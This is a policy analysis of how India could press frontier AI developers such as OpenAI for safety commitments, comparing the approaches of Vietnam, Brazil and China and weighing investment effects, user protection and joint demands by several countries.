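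Free users may become more valuable, though. OpenAI is opening self-service advertising on ChatGPT to Indian businesses, according to its *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*. For now, India's leverage over the company probably comes more from the money OpenAI expects to make there than from what it makes today.

The investment figures also need care, because they are promises and don't show how much anyone has spent. At the New Delhi summit in February, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, Fortune reported. The biggest pledges came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion by 2035). If both spend at an even pace, they will have spent a little over $50 billion after two years, so the minister was expecting a lot from other companies or counting money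 that won't arrive until the 2030s. Microsoft had committed $17.5 billion to India the year before.

OpenAI has agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business owned by Tata, an Indian conglomerate. Capacity should start at 100 megawatts and could reach 1 gigawatt. This gives India less leverage than if OpenAI owned the data centre, because a customer can leave more easily than an owner.

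The government is also a buyer. OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences to Indian educational institutions, including public ones such as the medical institute AIIMS New Delhi, according to *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Those institutions could ask for safety evidence when they renew their licences.

Finally, India can restrict a service. It banned TikTok in 2020, so companies have to take the threat seriously. But blocking ChatGPT would anger millions of students and office workers, and a government would do it only in an extreme case. A threat to refuse permission for one new feature is much more credible. Singh said OpenAI expected to make announcements about payments and UPI within weeks. OpenAI can't connect ChatGPT to UPI unless India's payment authorities agree, so the authorities could first ask OpenAI how often scams in Hindi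 succeed against ChatGPT.

### What weakens India's position?

India depends on the companies it would be threatening. The United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Fortune. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every hospital and public institution using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". If an Indian hospital runs its AI on a foreign company's servers, that company can turn it off.

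Models that anyone can download reduce this dependence, and many of the best are Chinese. China introduced export controls on AI in 2026, but *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, said the controls did not mean the end of downloadable models.

Officials also need to understand what they are asking for. In both the United States and China, the bodies with authority over AI "critically lack the specialized capacity to evaluate frontier models", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A ministry with fewer specialists than these bodies will find it even harder to tell a thorough safety report from a thin one. India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting in July that developing countries must close "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance,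 according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

Companies can also make countries compete for their investment. A developer that dislikes India's terms for a data centre can ask Malaysia or Vietnam for better ones.

Fast-growing markets also have to consider how Washington might respond to their rules. In July 2026 the US trade office announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry into Brazil's digital trade and electronic payments, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026). The announcement did not name Brazil's bill to regulate competition among large platforms, but eight days later 20 Republican members of Congress asked the office to raise the bill in trade talks. India also has digital rules and a national payment system, so its officials have reason to pay attention.

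Brazil's lower house passed the bill on 3 December by 311 votes to 160, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Lower House Passes Big Tech Rules* (2026). It did so despite trade pressure that made regulating American companies riskier. The Senate must still approve the bill.

The US government objects less to voluntary measures than to binding ones. Michael Kratsios, its delegate in New Delhi, said the US would "totally reject" global governance of AI, yet it endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests this may signal openness to voluntary cooperation. So although voluntary pledges are weak, India can probably ask for them without risking a trade dispute.

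### How did Vietnam, Brazil and China choose?

| | Who writes the commitments? | What law stands behind them? | Who can test a model? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Companies, often at the government's invitation | Consumer, technology and sector laws | The AI Safety Institute, with no guaranteed access to unreleased models | Consultation on an AI law still to come |
| Vietnam | The science ministry issues a voluntary ethics framework | An AI law with penalties | Registered assessors or the provider itself; inspectors can demand records | Law in force; main deadlines in 2027 |
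| Brazil | Congress is drafting rules instead | Existing law, such as copyright | Nobody under the AI bill until it passes | AI bill stuck in the lower house |
| China | An industry alliance guided by a ministry | Binding rules on particular subjects; no general AI law | A state think tank and a state-backed laboratory, among others | New round of tests announced for the summer |

Vietnam has gone furthest, with an AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026 and covers foreign organisations involved in AI activities in the country, according to the text in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026). Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk. The government then published a list of 46 high-risk systems, as Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law* (2026) reported in July.

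Vietnam's AI law has requirements that the New Delhi pledge lacks. Every high-risk system needs an assessment before use. For some systems, a registered outside body must do the assessment, and a foreign provider must have a business presence or a representative in Vietnam. For the rest, the provider can do the assessment itself, according to Dang and Le in *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system*. When something goes wrong, companies must give inspectors logs, training data and technical files, under an article in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*.

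But Vietnam's list classifies systems by their use. For example, according to Legal 500's *Who Pays When An AI System Causes Harm Despite Compliance?* (2026), a system that scores borrowers is high risk only if it makes the final decision, no independent loan officer has to approve the loan, and the loan meets a value test set by the central bank. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't count as high risk just because it can plan a cyberattack, so the law covers a bank's software better than the dangers that OpenAI's safety framework addresses.

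**Brazil** has a general AI bill, but it is moving slowly. The Senate approved it, and the lower house received it in March 2025. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the lower house's president, Hugo Motta, said deputies were still working on the text and progress depended on talks with the Senate. The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that by 5 November the committee still had no opinion to vote on. Most of the Senate's version would take effect 730 days after publication, so even a law published in January 2027 would mostly not apply until 2029.

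A committee also approved a separate consumer bill in June. It includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

Existing law has worked faster. A São Paulo court has already issued an injunction against Meta in a copyright case brought by news publishers. This supports the Indian ministry's argument that a country can act against AI companies without a separate AI law, at least where an older law covers the harm.

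**China** combines pledges with binding rules. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the Seoul commitments. Both include red-teaming and transparency about what models can do. The Chinese text has more on data security and open-source models, while the Seoul text focuses on danger thresholds.

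The alliance behind the Chinese pledge takes guidance from the industry ministry. Its work on self-regulation in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs can therefore expect parts of its pledge to become regulation. In April 2026 the ministry and nine other bodies also required companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

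CAICT, the ministry's think tank, also tests models. It rated nine of 15 downloadable coding models from three Chinese developers as medium risk and two as high risk, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. For its 2026 evaluations, CAICT invited companies to register their models and promised to issue certificates and publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

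Chinese tests tend to focus on whether a model follows domestic laws, policies and values, so a good result may partly reflect what the model won't say about politics. China's separate AI safety association, launched in February 2025, had no dedicated staff or budget of its own later that year, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

India can copy only part of China's approach. China's main developers are Chinese, so officials can summon them at any time. India has similar power over Sarvam but not over OpenAI. However, an Indian university could repeat CAICT's tests on downloadable models now, without anyone's permission.

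### Do binding rules drive companies away?

There is little evidence so far. Vietnam's law is too new to provide much, since most high-risk systems already running have until March or September 2027 to comply. Even if investment fell next year, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from the effects of electricity prices or tariffs.

An internet industry association estimates that adapting to Brazil's platform bill would cost R$2.76 billion to R$11.34 billion over ten years, or at most about R$1.1 billion a year. The finance ministry expects consumers and businesses to gain R$15.3 billion to R$50.6 billion a year, so even the lowest gain is more than ten times the highest cost. But both sides have an interest in the result, and the bill is about competition, so neither estimate is much use for judging the cost of safety tests.

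India also provides a little evidence. Eight days after Vaishnaw announced his plan to regulate AI, Business Standard published Raji's interview, in which he said OpenAI wanted to invest more in India. Executives routinely say this about countries they visit, but at least the prospect of a law didn't make him more guarded. Singh later named trust and security among the factors that decide whether Indian businesses adopt AI, so a sensible rule might even help OpenAI sell to them.

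Where a company builds a data centre probably depends more on power and land than on whether it must test a chatbot in Tamil. Modest safety rules are therefore unlikely to deter much investment, though a rule that made companies hand over their models' weights might.

The worry about local firms is more serious. Under Vietnam's law, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must usually compensate people the system harms, even if it followed every rule. It can recover the money from the developer if they have agreed to this. A big bank in Hanoi may get such a clause into its contract with a foreign supplier, but a small clinic probably won't. The clinic would then usually have to pay for harm caused by a model it didn't build and can't inspect.

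Governments can write rules that avoid this. Brazil's platform bill applies only to companies with very large revenues, and an AI law could likewise put the most expensive duties on the largest developers.

### Do Indian users get weaker protection?

People in India have weaker legal protection against frontier developers than people in Europe or California, where the state can penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework or breaking safety duties. Vietnamese users will also have a clearer route than Indian users to compensation for harm from high-risk systems. India has some strict rules, such as a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content, but they mostly don't cover how a developer tests a model.

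There doesn't seem to be public evidence that a leading developer has deliberately given Indian users weaker safeguards, though companies do change features and prices by country. OpenAI launched its cheaper Go plan in India first, is adding Hindi voices, and is exploring a distinct version of its products for the country. Raji said the focus was on voice, Android phones and places with unreliable internet connections, and did not describe any difference in safeguards.

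One likely reason is that keeping a separate, weaker set of filters for India would take extra work, and attackers elsewhere could try to reach the model through an Indian account. Indians therefore probably benefit from many safeguards that companies built with American and European regulators in mind.

A distinct Indian version of the product could change this. If OpenAI used a smaller model to cope with slow connections, test results for the American product would no longer show how safe the Indian one was. Voice raises the same problem, since a filter that catches a typed request for a scam script may miss a spoken one that switches between Hindi and English. Indian officials should ask about these differences before the launch, when the product is easier to change.

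Disclosure already differs by country, because European officials receive safety reports that the public may not see. India could ask for the same reports, with trade secrets removed if necessary. Since companies have already written the reports, a company that refused would have to explain why it shares them with European officials but not Indian officials.

### Would it help to ask together?

Countries with small markets gain most from joint demands. Suppose a set of safety tests costs a developer $30 million, and the developer earns $10 million a year in each of five countries. If only one country demands the tests, the developer does better by leaving. If all five require the same tests, refusing would cost the developer $50 million a year, so it will probably agree. If each country insists on its own version, the total cost rises to $150 million and the developer may leave all five.

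This works only if the governments all keep making the same demand. A company could offer one of them a data centre in return for dropping it, and the other four would have a much weaker case. They also have to agree on what to test. India, Brazil and Vietnam could probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with payment fraud or give dangerous medical doses. They would be much less likely to agree on political speech, and a joint test that included it could be used for censorship.

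Vietnam's law already provides for international cooperation on recognising safety assessments. If India had an accredited laboratory, the two countries could accept each other's results, and a company that might now need two tests would pay for only one. Each country would still have to test in its own languages.

Shared purchasing terms would be easier to agree on than a treaty, and they would be less likely to provoke Washington, because customers are free to choose what they buy. Brookings and a European think tank have recommended using standards and procurement to manage dependence on foreign AI. But Fortune found little concrete progress at the New Delhi summit towards a coalition of middle-sized powers.

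AIIMS New Delhi and the public business schools with ChatGPT licences could agree now on a single page of safety requirements and attach it to every licence renewal.
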